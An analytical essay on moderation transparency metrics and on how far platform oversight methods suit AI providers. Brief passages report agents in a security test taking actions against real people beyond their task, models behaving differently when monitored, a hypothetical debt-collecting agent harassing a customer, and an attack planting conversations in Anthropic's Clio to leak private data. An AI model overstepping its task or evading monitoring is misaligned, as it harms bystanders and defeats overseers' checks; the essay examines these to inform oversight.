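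The proactive rate covers only content that the company removed, so it can't show what the software missed. It also depends on how often users report things. People who are bullied often report it, and software has trouble recognising bullying without context, which probably explains why Facebook's rate was much lower for bullying than for threats. The rate would mean almost nothing for a chatbot, because hardly anybody except the user sees the conversation and could report it, so the rate would be high even if the company's software were poor.

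Prevalence is more informative because it comes from a random sample of everything people viewed. Facebook (2019) compared it with measuring air pollution. A post viewed a million times is a million times as likely to be sampled as a post viewed once. Views of a harmful post count whether Facebook found it too late, left it waiting for review, wrongly approved it or never noticed it. Because prevalence combines all these failures, a rise doesn't show which stage of moderation failed.

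### Facebook's two accounts of hate speech

In 2021, Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found more than 97% before any user complained, up from 23.6% when it first published the figure. Internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen gave a very different impression.

Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carried the opening of a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes two internal Facebook estimates. In mid-2019, a senior engineer calculated that automated systems removed posts that accounted for 2% of hate speech views on the platform. In March 2021, another team put the share at 3% to 5%. That team also estimated that the systems removed 0.6% of the content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. Later that year, Facebook published a proactive rate of 96.7% for the same category.

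An example shows how both sets of figures can be right. Suppose users post 10,000 hateful items. In the first year, the company removes 388 that its software found and 112 that users reported. In the second year, it spends less time on users' reports and removes only 12 of the items they report.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Removed after software found them | 388 | 388 |
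| Removed after a user's report | 112 | 12 |
| Total removals | 500 | 400 |
| Proactive rate | 78% | 97% |
| Share of hateful posts removed | 5% | 4% |

The software is no better in the second year, and the company removes less hate speech, yet its proactive rate has risen from 78% to 97%. According to the Journal, Facebook similarly cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints in 2019 and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its software look more successful in the public figures. Better software must also have contributed to the rise in Facebook's rate from 23.6%, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each cause contributed.

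The internal estimates also have weaknesses. The Journal described them as shares of views, but the filings in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quote what appears to be the same 2019 note, which estimated that Facebook acted on about 2% of the hate speech itself. The two measures could differ greatly, since one popular post can get more views than thousands of others combined. Still, several groups of employees produced estimates in the low single digits, and one called its figure of less than 5% optimistic. The 2021 note quoted in CBS News' *Whistleblower* estimated that Facebook acted on 3% to 5% of hate speech "despite being the best in the world at it".

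In Facebook's reply, *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) conceded that the proactive rate doesn't show what the company misses. He argued that people should judge the company by prevalence, the share of views that are of hate speech, but did not offer a higher estimate. Facebook kept a high threshold for automatic deletion and could show less certain cases to fewer people. Prevalence had fallen by almost half over three quarters, to 0.05% of views.

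This is a reasonable defence. In the earlier example, if each of the 10,000 hateful posts gets 50 views, and people view a billion items in total, prevalence is 0.05%. Suppose the company then shows the 9,600 posts it hasn't removed half as often. Prevalence falls to 0.026%, and users are better off even though the company has removed no more posts. But prevalence would also fall by half if people watched twice as many harmless videos and saw as much hate speech as before. A company should therefore publish the estimated number of harmful views as well as the percentage.

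An average can also hide who sees the harm. Half a million views could mean that half a million people each saw one hateful post, or that 5,000 people each saw a hundred. According to one of the documents that Haugen's lawyers cited, Facebook never flagged much of the anti-Muslim content in India because it lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers, a gap that a worldwide prevalence of 0.05% could not have revealed.

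### How large a sample does prevalence need?

When a harm is rare, most of a random sample is harmless, so a company has to check a very large sample to measure it well. The approximate number of items is:

sample size = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × e²)

Here p is the true rate, e is the acceptable error as a fraction of that rate, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. For a true rate of 0.05% and an error of 10%, the company needs a random sample of about 768,000 items. It could expect about 384 of them to be harmful and its estimate to fall between 0.045% and 0.055%.

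| True rate | Sample for an error of 10% | Sample for an error of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 256,000 | 10,200 |
| 0.07% | 548,000 | 22,000 |
| 0.05% | 768,000 | 31,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.8 million | 154,000 |
| 0.001% | 38 million | 1.5 million |

A reviewer who judged 200 posts a day would need more than 17 working years to get through 768,000 posts. If the posts were long conversations that took an hour each, the same reviewer would need about 440 working years.

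A small sample with no harmful items proves very little. If the true rate were 0.03%, a random sample of 10,000 items would still contain no harmful ones about 5% of the time. A company that finds none can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.03%. For a chatbot with a billion exchanges a day, that could still mean up to 300,000 harmful ones.

The company can save work by sampling flagged and unflagged items separately. Suppose a classifier flags 0.2% of conversations, a fifth of those flags are correct, and the flags catch 80% of the harm. Checking 5,000 flagged conversations and 100,000 unflagged ones would give an estimate within about 13% of the true rate. A simple random sample would need about 440,000 conversations to be as accurate.

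This method also measures recall, though less precisely. The 100,000 unflagged conversations would contain only about ten harmful ones, so the company could estimate its recall only as between roughly 71% and 91%. The public would still learn more from that range than from a proactive rate of 97%.

Larger samples don't help if the labels are wrong or the labelling changes. On Instagram, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta attributed to new training and procedures for the people labelling the samples. Meta also planned to use AI to help measure prevalence from its next report onwards. That report showed a fall in adult nudity on Facebook, which Meta credited to better enforcement by language models, but the new way of measuring could account for part of the fall. To show how much, Meta would have to label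 the same sample by both methods and publish the difference.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave percentages close to prevalence figures for three mental health problems. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, so readers can convert the percentages into numbers of people.

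| What the conversations indicated | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so they can't be added together. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

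OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the estimates, because a headline about a million suicidal users was predictable. But it gave no sample sizes or margins of error. If the true rate was 0.15%, OpenAI would have needed to check about 256,000 users to estimate it within 10%. It would also have needed to check everything those users wrote that week, since one message may be the only sign. Software can do this, and running it on every user would eliminate sampling error, but the software's mistakes would then matter far more.

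Suppose software flagged 0.15% of users and caught 90% of those at risk. Any estimate of how many users were at risk would depend heavily on how often the software flagged users who were not at risk.

| Share of other users wrongly flagged | True share at risk | People at risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% | 1.3 million |
| 0.05% | 0.11% | 890,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 440,000 |

A false positive rate of 0.07% could produce the entire estimate for psychosis and mania even if there were no real cases. Missed cases would make the estimates too low. If the software made no false flags but caught only half of the people at risk of suicide, the true number would be 2.4 million. OpenAI may have corrected for both kinds of mistake, but it did not publish the error rates others would need to do the same. It warned that small differences in measurement could change the results considerably, and that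 future estimates might not be comparable with these. A later estimate of 0.10% for suicide risk would therefore not prove that fewer users were in danger.

The figures also measure users' distress, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Someone who mentions suicide and gets a kind, sensible answer may be safer as a result. Outsiders most need to know how often ChatGPT answers badly. OpenAI estimated that its latest update had reduced unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65% in real use, but it didn't give the rate before or after. A fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 2% to 0.7% are both reductions of 65%. If each of the 1.2 million users received one relevant answer a week, a 7% rate would mean 84,000 unsatisfactory answers a week, and a 0.7% rate would mean 8,400.

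OpenAI published full scores for a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new model gave satisfactory answers 91% of the time, and its predecessor 77%. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the remaining 9% doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. The clinicians who rated the responses agreed on what counted as a good answer only 71% to 77% of the time.

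### What did compulsory reporting achieve?

Germany was an early test of whether a law could produce better figures. Its Network Enforcement Act required large social networks to report every six months on how they handled complaints about illegal content. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019) gives the results for the first half of 2018.

| Service | Complaints | Posts removed |
|---|---|---|
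| Facebook | 886 | 362 |
| YouTube | 215,000 | 58,000 |
| Twitter | 265,000 | 29,000 |

Facebook reported few complaints from German users because it counted only those submitted through its form for legal complaints. It put that form in its Help Center and left it out of the ordinary reporting menu, which most people used. YouTube and Twitter let people complain under the law directly from a post.

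In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for publishing an incomplete report. *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook* (Drabiniok, 2019) says the authority also faulted the company's account of how it organised its reviews and what it told people who complained. The maximum fine for a faulty report was €5 million, according to Drabiniok, which was little threat to a company of Facebook's size. But the case established that a company can't hide complaints by making them hard to file. The authority could spot the problem easily because it had comparable figures from YouTube and Twitter.

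To get more detail, the EU has since September 2023 required very large platforms to send the European Commission a record of every moderation decision they take in the EU, with the reason for it. These records go into the public DSA Transparency Database. *Automated Transparency* (2024) considers this revolutionary compared with ordinary reports or audits, because companies have to keep updating the data and anyone can analyse it.

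Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They compared the records with each other and with the platforms' own transparency reports, and found many that were inconsistent, with X's the worst. This was partly because the database's categories did not suit everything the platforms needed to report.

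*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes inconsistencies between platforms' transparency reports and their entries in the database. X reported automating some of its moderation but recorded no automated decisions in the database. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but recorded no fully automated decisions. A researcher who relied on the database would have concluded that people were involved in every decision on Facebook and Instagram.

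The problems lasted beyond the first few months. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, examined 1.58 billion moderation records from eight platforms between March and October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had described extensive measures to protect the elections in their risk reports, but the researchers found no significant change in the eight platforms' recorded moderation around the vote. They could not tell whether the measures made little difference to enforcement or the records were too vague to show it.

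The biggest problem with the database is that outsiders can't use it to judge how well a platform moderates, and more records of the same kind would not change that. It contains only decisions to restrict content or accounts, so it leaves out harmful posts that a platform missed or decided to leave up. It also doesn't include the restricted posts, so outsiders can't check whether a decision was right. If AI providers had to file a similar record for every ban, the public would get millions of entries and still not know how many bans were mistakes.

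Standard templates for the twice-yearly DSA reports have achieved more. They led Facebook to publish its 52% recall for automated moderation, a metric that is not among the five in *Sharing results*, Meta's guide to its voluntary report. Even before the templates, the DSA's questions about staff produced useful answers. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues point out in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) that X's first report listed more than 2,000 moderators for English but at most two each for Italian, Dutch and Polish. But companies may still fill in the templates differently, as the platforms' incomplete figures for individual languages showed.

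The Commission's first fine under the DSA also concerned transparency. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million because the site's paid blue checkmarks misled users about whose identity X had verified, its ad archive lacked required information, and it obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data. The fine did not cover X's inconsistent records in the Transparency Database, but access for researchers may matter more, because researchers who can collect posts themselves don't have to rely on the company's count.

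### What do auditors check?

Meta had its figures audited before EU law required it. The accounting firm EY examined the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 and found them "fairly stated, in all material respects", according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). The audit tested the figures against specified criteria, which helps protect against false or careless numbers. But a correctly calculated proactive rate of 97% would pass even if Facebook missed 96% of the hate speech.

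The DSA requires a broader audit each year. Very large platforms must assess the risks their services create, and outside auditors check whether they have met their obligations. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes one case in which an auditor contradicted the company that had hired it. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. The auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The audit made the disagreement public, but Pornhub had not changed its position since the first rating.

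Other companies' risk reports can leave out what matters most. X acknowledged in 2026 that AI makes it cheaper to produce fake intimate images, but it mostly treated the danger as coming from images made elsewhere, even though Grok had been posting sexualised images on X only months earlier. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. It was unclear what share of all AI-generated videos on TikTok this was, so the number doesn't show how thorough the labelling was.

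Scott and Jahangir note that the reports and audits don't show whether users are safe. An auditor could get closer to an answer by drawing its own random sample of content and having its own experts label it. For a chatbot, auditors would need access to private conversations, so the company would first have to remove names and other identifying details.

### Reports from AI providers

Bommasani and colleagues argued in February 2024 that AI developers should start publishing regular transparency reports before a scandal forced them to. Social platforms had mostly waited for a scandal. Google published the first report on government requests in 2010, and many other companies followed after Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance in 2013. Reports on how companies enforced their own rules came later, beginning with the online marketplace Etsy in 2015.

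The proposal sets out six principles. Bernard (2024) explains in *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* that social platforms' reports more or less follow the first three and generally fall short on the others. The table compares these reports with what AI providers publish now.

| Principle | Meaning | How AI providers compare |
|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | All the information is in one place | OpenAI spreads its figures over blog posts, a trust page and its DSA reports |
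| Structure | The report answers a clear set of questions | The DSA templates do this, but only for some features |
| Context | Readers learn what the figures mean | Anthropic explains the limits of its DSA report |
| Independent specification | Outsiders choose what to report | OpenAI will choose the data in its new safety report |
| Standardisation | Companies report the same things in the same way | OpenAI publishes a total for police referrals and Anthropic doesn't |
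| Methodology | The company explains its calculations | OpenAI gave no sample sizes for its mental health estimates |

Bommasani and colleagues specified the contents using the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose. In 2023, the average score was 37 out of 100. Meta's Llama 2 came first with 54 and Amazon's Titan Text last with 12. The average rose to 58 in 2024 but fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, which included new companies and tougher questions about usage and monitoring. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. Because the companies and questions changed, the fall doesn't prove that any developer became more secretive. The index also rewards disclosure regardless of what a company discloses, so a developer could score well by describing a poor monitoring system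 in detail.

Such reports also have drawbacks. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that companies need staff and software to produce them, which might take money from safety work, and that a company can use a report as marketing. They see transparency as a way to find out what a company does, which is useful only if somebody can act on the information.

Anthropic voluntarily publishes some figures, including bans and appeals, but its compulsory report under EU law is narrower. *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA. Anthropic describes blocking web addresses that lead to illegal material in search results, banning accounts and responding to users' reports. It also says the EU's templates are "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai. The complaint is fair because the EU designed the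 templates for services where people publish things, and they have no obvious place to record that Claude refused to answer. OpenAI, which has reported on ChatGPT under the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024, has a similar problem.

OpenAI's planned Community Safety Report could fill some of these gaps. The first edition will cover July to December 2026, and another will follow every six months. OpenAI has promised to explain how it detects and responds to violence and other dangers, how well its safeguards work, and what it has learned from anonymised cases. But Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, bans, automatically ended chats or the error rate of its age prediction software. It has promised to share "meaningful findings", but OpenAI itself will decide which findings qualify.

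OpenAI could easily improve its reporting by publishing how many adults correct the mistakes of its age prediction software. Adults whom the software takes for teenagers can confirm their age through a company called Persona, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*. Like successful appeals against bans, these corrections would reveal only some of the software's mistakes, and none of the cases where it takes a teenager for an adult.

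### What does ChatGPT's EU designation cover?

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which makes it subject to the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It will have to assess and reduce risks including illegal content, harm to minors and damage to users' mental health. It will also have to undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

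The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people don't mainly use ChatGPT to search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service, and it's still unclear how far the new duties will extend to ordinary chats. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, but not for its private messages.

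Some of the worst harm may have nothing to do with search. A teenager could talk to ChatGPT about suicide for months without it ever looking anything up. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the DSA could still cover such conversations, because it also requires companies to assess systems related to the designated service, and the chat function could count as one. If OpenAI disagrees, the question may end up in court. Until the question is settled, OpenAI could publish a thorough risk assessment of its search results and say little about the conversations that led to the lawsuits against it.

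The designation leaves other gaps. It applies to ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover products that other companies build with OpenAI's models. The duty to file individual decisions in the Transparency Database falls on online platforms, so OpenAI probably won't have to file its bans there. Researchers without special approval can ask for publicly accessible data, but most conversations with ChatGPT are private. To study anything important, researchers will need approval and will depend on OpenAI to supply the data.

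### Figures a useful AI report would contain

A short set of figures would make an AI provider's report much harder to misread:

- **The estimated number of harmful conversations, with the sample size and margin of error.** OpenAI's mental health estimates had neither.
- **Recall, measured on a random sample that includes unflagged conversations.** Facebook's proactive rate of 97% said nothing about the hate speech it missed.
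- **The rate of harmful answers before and after a change.** A reduction of 65% could leave 84,000 bad answers or 8,400.
- **Results for each major language and country.** Facebook's worldwide average hid its lack of Hindi and Bengali classifiers.
- **Complaints from every reporting channel, and how many received a reply.** Facebook counted 886 complaints in Germany because it left out the ones people made through its ordinary menu.
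- **Bans by reason, with an error rate from random re-review.** The DSA database holds more than a billion decisions but not the evidence to judge them.
- **The share of all use that the report covers.** A report on ChatGPT's search function could leave out most of what people do with it.
- **Old and new results for the same sample whenever the method changes.** On Instagram, retraining the reviewers made nudity appear to increase.

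## Where does the comparison with platforms break down?

Platforms' moderation methods work best for AI providers when a person misuses a chatbot through an account the provider controls. They work less well when nobody else sees the conversation, when the harm builds up over many steps, or when the model runs on somebody's own computer. They also reveal little about harms so rare that no random sample would contain one.

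### The case for learning from platforms

*Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (Appel, 2024) makes the fullest academic case for the comparison. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, published a later version as a position paper in 2025. Appel listed 21 features of generative AI and social media and found that the two share 12. Both record what users do, adapt to users and rely on opaque algorithms. Both require content moderation, and critics have accused both of political bias.

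Appel considered most of the differences to be matters of degree for regulatory purposes. He recommended that AI companies copy several things platforms already have, including oversight boards, researcher access, and staff with local knowledge outside the United States. But a count of shared features doesn't show which ones matter most. Appel's list also describes chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so it leaves out agents and downloadable models.

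Carozza and Nossel (2025), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that users should be able to challenge a false or harmful answer, get a reply, and reach a person if the harm is severe. They also want companies to bring in extra human experts during wars and disasters. They call AI companies' content policies "paper-thin", noting that Meta AI's policy is just over three pages long, while Meta's rules for social media are about 80. The criticism is a little unfair to OpenAI, whose Model Spec is much longer than the usage policy they measured.

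Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, draws on experience at TikTok. Platforms found that adding safety measures after launch costs far more than designing them in, and they took years to start sharing information about threats. Governments also made mistakes, and Vykhrest describes Germany's Network Enforcement Act as a blunt law that followed a public outcry.

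All these writers have worked for or with platforms, or on their oversight, so they could be expected to find that experience useful. None of them tests whether harm fell after an AI company applied a lesson from platforms.

### Is moderation worth copying at all?

Platforms have often moderated badly. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, called content moderation "still awful", and Facebook's own staff estimated in 2021 that the company acted on only 3% to 5% of hate speech. Forum AI argues that the industry spent fifteen years asking whether each post should stay up, when it should have asked what kind of information people ought to see.

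Gahntz nonetheless thought AI companies could learn from moderation, and a well-documented failure can be more useful than a vague success. Facebook handled Myanmar terribly and had too few reviewers who could read Burmese. An AI company entering a new country can learn from this that it should hire people who speak the language.

This reply works only if people know what caused the failure, and nobody knows whether any affordable system could have found most of Facebook's hate speech. In other cases, a company knew what would help and chose not to pay for it. Those cases are a warning about commercial pressure, which AI companies also face and which a better review procedure won't remove.

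### Nobody else sees the conversation

Even a private message on a platform has a recipient who can complain, but a chat with an AI system usually involves only the user and the model. The provider therefore has to scan conversations to find harm. Scanning raises the same privacy objections as police referrals but affects far more people.

Private chats also lack some of the signals that platforms rely on, because people don't reshare them. Forum AI explains that a misinformation classifier might barely use a post's wording and depend mainly on how quickly, and in what pattern, people shared it.

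A provider can learn something without having staff read individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by topic, and leaves out personal details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
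4. A second model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group.
5. Another check removes any description that still contains private information.

Staff then see the descriptions and the size of each group. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio can find problems that nobody thought to look for. It uncovered a network of accounts all asking Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also showed that Anthropic's classifiers were wrongly flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, while often missing translations of sexually explicit text.

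Clio's privacy protections limit what it can find. Suppose it analyses a million conversations and discards every group with fewer than 50. A harm that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would appear about ten times, so a group containing only those conversations would be discarded. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it therefore switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace a group back to particular accounts.

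Even the safety version can't show what a user intended or what they did after the conversation, and it can't prove that a harm is absent. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Outsiders face further limits. In 2026, Anthropic let research teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* reports that a badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the original conversations. According to an appendix by Anthropic, the data excluded business customers and everyone using Claude through its programming interface, so the studies could not cover products that other companies build on Claude.

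Aggregation doesn't guarantee privacy either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio by planting conversations in its data. The resulting summaries revealed an invented patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases. An outside audit for Anthropic had failed to identify any real user, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it did not rule out their kind of attack.

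Random sampling, which platforms use to measure prevalence, is still useful for private chats because it doesn't depend on complaints. Waiting for users' reports, as Facebook did at first, would miss most of the harm.

### The provider's own model writes the answers

OpenAI can change how ChatGPT writes, but Facebook has no such control over its users. If ChatGPT gives dangerous advice about combining two medicines, OpenAI can retrain it and prevent thousands of similar answers, while a platform would have to find and delete thousands of posts. Forum AI argues that AI companies should therefore put most of their effort into training and treat filters on finished answers as a last resort. That makes sense for ordinary mistakes, but filters remain important against people who try hundreds of wordings until one gets a harmful answer.

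A fault in the model also affects all users at once. If one of Facebook's 15,000 reviewers misunderstood a rule, that person might make 200 bad decisions a day, but colleagues would still get similar cases right. A model that misunderstands the same rule may misapply it in every similar conversation. Checking a sample of decisions, as platforms do, is therefore even more valuable at an AI company, provided that the people who train the model see the results.

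Legal protection may differ too. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most claims over what their users post. Section 230 covers information that somebody else provides, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model. Carozza and Nossel report that legal experts largely expect chatbots to lack similar protection.

Courts have only begun to decide such questions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to its chatbot, died by suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words, but a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. The parties settled in early 2026, so no higher court ruled on the argument. In Canada, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website's chatbot was a separate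 legal entity.

A company that is liable for its model's answers has a stronger reason to prevent harm than a platform protected by Section 230. It may also be reluctant to keep records showing that it knew about a fault. Platforms' experience of reviewing cases should still apply to AI systems, but their behaviour under legal protection is a poor guide to what AI companies will do without it.

### Harm that builds up over many steps

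Suppose a business tells an AI agent to collect an unpaid bill. The agent sends the customer a polite email, then another every ten minutes, and then writes to her employer and her parents. A reviewer who saw only one of these messages would probably allow it, but together they amount to harassment.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes a 2026 incident in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Agents in a cybersecurity test took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI had given them internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of the tests.

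Checking each step separately can also produce too many false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps at random, it has about a 39% chance of flagging a harmless 500-step task at least once. Many long tasks could therefore be interrupted at an error rate that looks excellent for single posts.

When people began misspelling slurs to get past classifiers, platforms learned to look at how accounts behaved over time. An AI provider can likewise judge a whole conversation or task, as well as its separate parts. Platforms' habit of removing harmful content after it's posted is much less useful for AI agents, because nobody can unsend an agent's emails. A company should require a person's approval before an agent does something it can't undo, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a file.

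### Models that may notice the monitoring

Platforms have long dealt with spammers, who also change their behaviour to avoid detection. But a Facebook post stays the same when Meta picks it for a random sample, whereas a model might act differently if it detects a test. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a Chinese news report about it, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), advanced models are becoming harder to monitor and sometimes behave differently when monitored.

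Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Random samples of real use become more important, because ordinary conversations contain fewer signs of which ones will be checked. The company also needs records that the model can't alter, such as network logs on a separate system. Otherwise, if a model left an action out of its own account of a task, the people checking the sample could miss it.

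### Models that anyone can download

People can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so its developer has no conversations to sample and no accounts to ban. A company that runs the model for customers can monitor how they use it, but nobody monitors a copy on a home computer.

These models are not far behind the ones companies keep on their own servers. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If a provider bans criminals for using its newest model in a new kind of attack, it may delay them only a few months before they can do the same thing unobserved. The provider should use that time to warn the people who might be attacked.

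Websites that distribute models can moderate them to some extent. In June 2022, a developer uploaded GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a far-right message board, to Hugging Face. As Gahntz recounts, Hugging Face blocked downloads but left the documentation and discussion online. It had found no licence or access control that would restrict the model to research. Blocking downloads doesn't remove copies that people have already made.

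Platforms' moderation methods still work when AI output is posted on a platform. If someone makes a fake nude image at home and posts it on Instagram, other users can report it and hash matching can find copies. But someone who uses a downloaded model to plan an attack may never post anything, which would leave platforms with nothing to detect.

### Catastrophes too rare to measure

Suppose a chatbot has a billion exchanges a day, and once a year someone misuses it in an exchange that leads to a catastrophe. If the company checked a million random exchanges every day, it would have only a 0.1% chance of seeing that exchange, so its published estimate of catastrophic misuse would almost certainly be zero.

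A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a company's risk is low. If catastrophes occur at random, the company can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about three a year. To rule out a rate above one every ten years with the same confidence, it would need 30 years without a catastrophe, and the models would have changed completely by then.

Averages can also hide the difference between minor and extreme harm. If a chatbot produces half as many insults but helps one person make a biological weapon, its total of harmful exchanges will still fall. Severe risks need separate targets, and for such risks the platforms' escalation procedures are more useful than their statistics.

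Near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, offer more evidence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate from medicine that near misses are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm. At the upper end of that estimate, a type of accident that happened once a decade would have 30 near misses a year. The ratio for AI could be very different, and a determined attacker may succeed without any near miss. But companies can study accidents this way only if people voluntarily report near misses to them.

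### What aviation, medicine and software security do better

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which runs the system and has no power to punish pilots, removes their names from the reports. Pilots who report also get some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. Wei and Heim write that the system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

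Content moderation has no good counterpart to a system in which people report their own mistakes, because it mostly deals with reports of what other people have done wrong. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes one such mistake. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's instruction to stay out of an area of controlled airspace, and he understood that he could enter. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could have caused a collision on another day.

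The NASA system is hard to copy. A similar one for American railways, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener to join, since developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information.

Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a draft scheme for sharing AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. The industry coalition behind it has more than 120 member organisations. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that participants would have to disclose certain agent failures and keep detailed records. Accascina mainly criticises the scheme for having no equivalent of NASA, since the participating organisations would run it and governments would only observe. He wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be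 public by default. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that air traffic controllers can see a plane stray without anyone reporting it, whereas the public may learn of an AI failure only if the company chooses to disclose it. A voluntary scheme therefore can't replace compulsory reporting of serious incidents.

Drug regulators are better at finding harms that nobody predicted. Clinical trials are too small to reveal every rare side effect, so the US Food and Drug Administration collects reports after a product goes on sale. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of these reports come from manufacturers with a legal duty to report. Analysts can then check whether a problem appears unusually often in reports about one product. An AI provider could do the same with complaints about different versions of a model, as in this invented example.

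| | All complaints | Complaints about advice to stop taking medication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Other versions | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

The problem is ten times as common among complaints about the new version. The company can calculate this without knowing how many people used each version. The result is a reason to investigate but not proof that the new version caused the problem, because a news story could also have prompted the complaints. This method works only if the complaint form lets people describe a harm in their own words, because a fixed list of categories would leave out anything new.

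Under well-established rules in software security, an outsider who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the details. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed infrastructure and good practice for third parties to report AI flaws in a similar way. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, explain that an attack on one model often works on others, but that a researcher might need a day or more to fill in the forms to warn a dozen organisations. Lauren McIlvenny, an adviser to the project quoted by CMU, points out that a person who finds a flaw in one system usually doesn't check whether other companies' products share it.

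In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts and built a tool that can prepare one report for many recipients. The form has six required questions and up to 30 in total, depending on the problem. The tool directs people who have found child sexual abuse material to the proper authorities because it can't lawfully accept that material. It is still a demonstration and delivers reports to only a few organisations.

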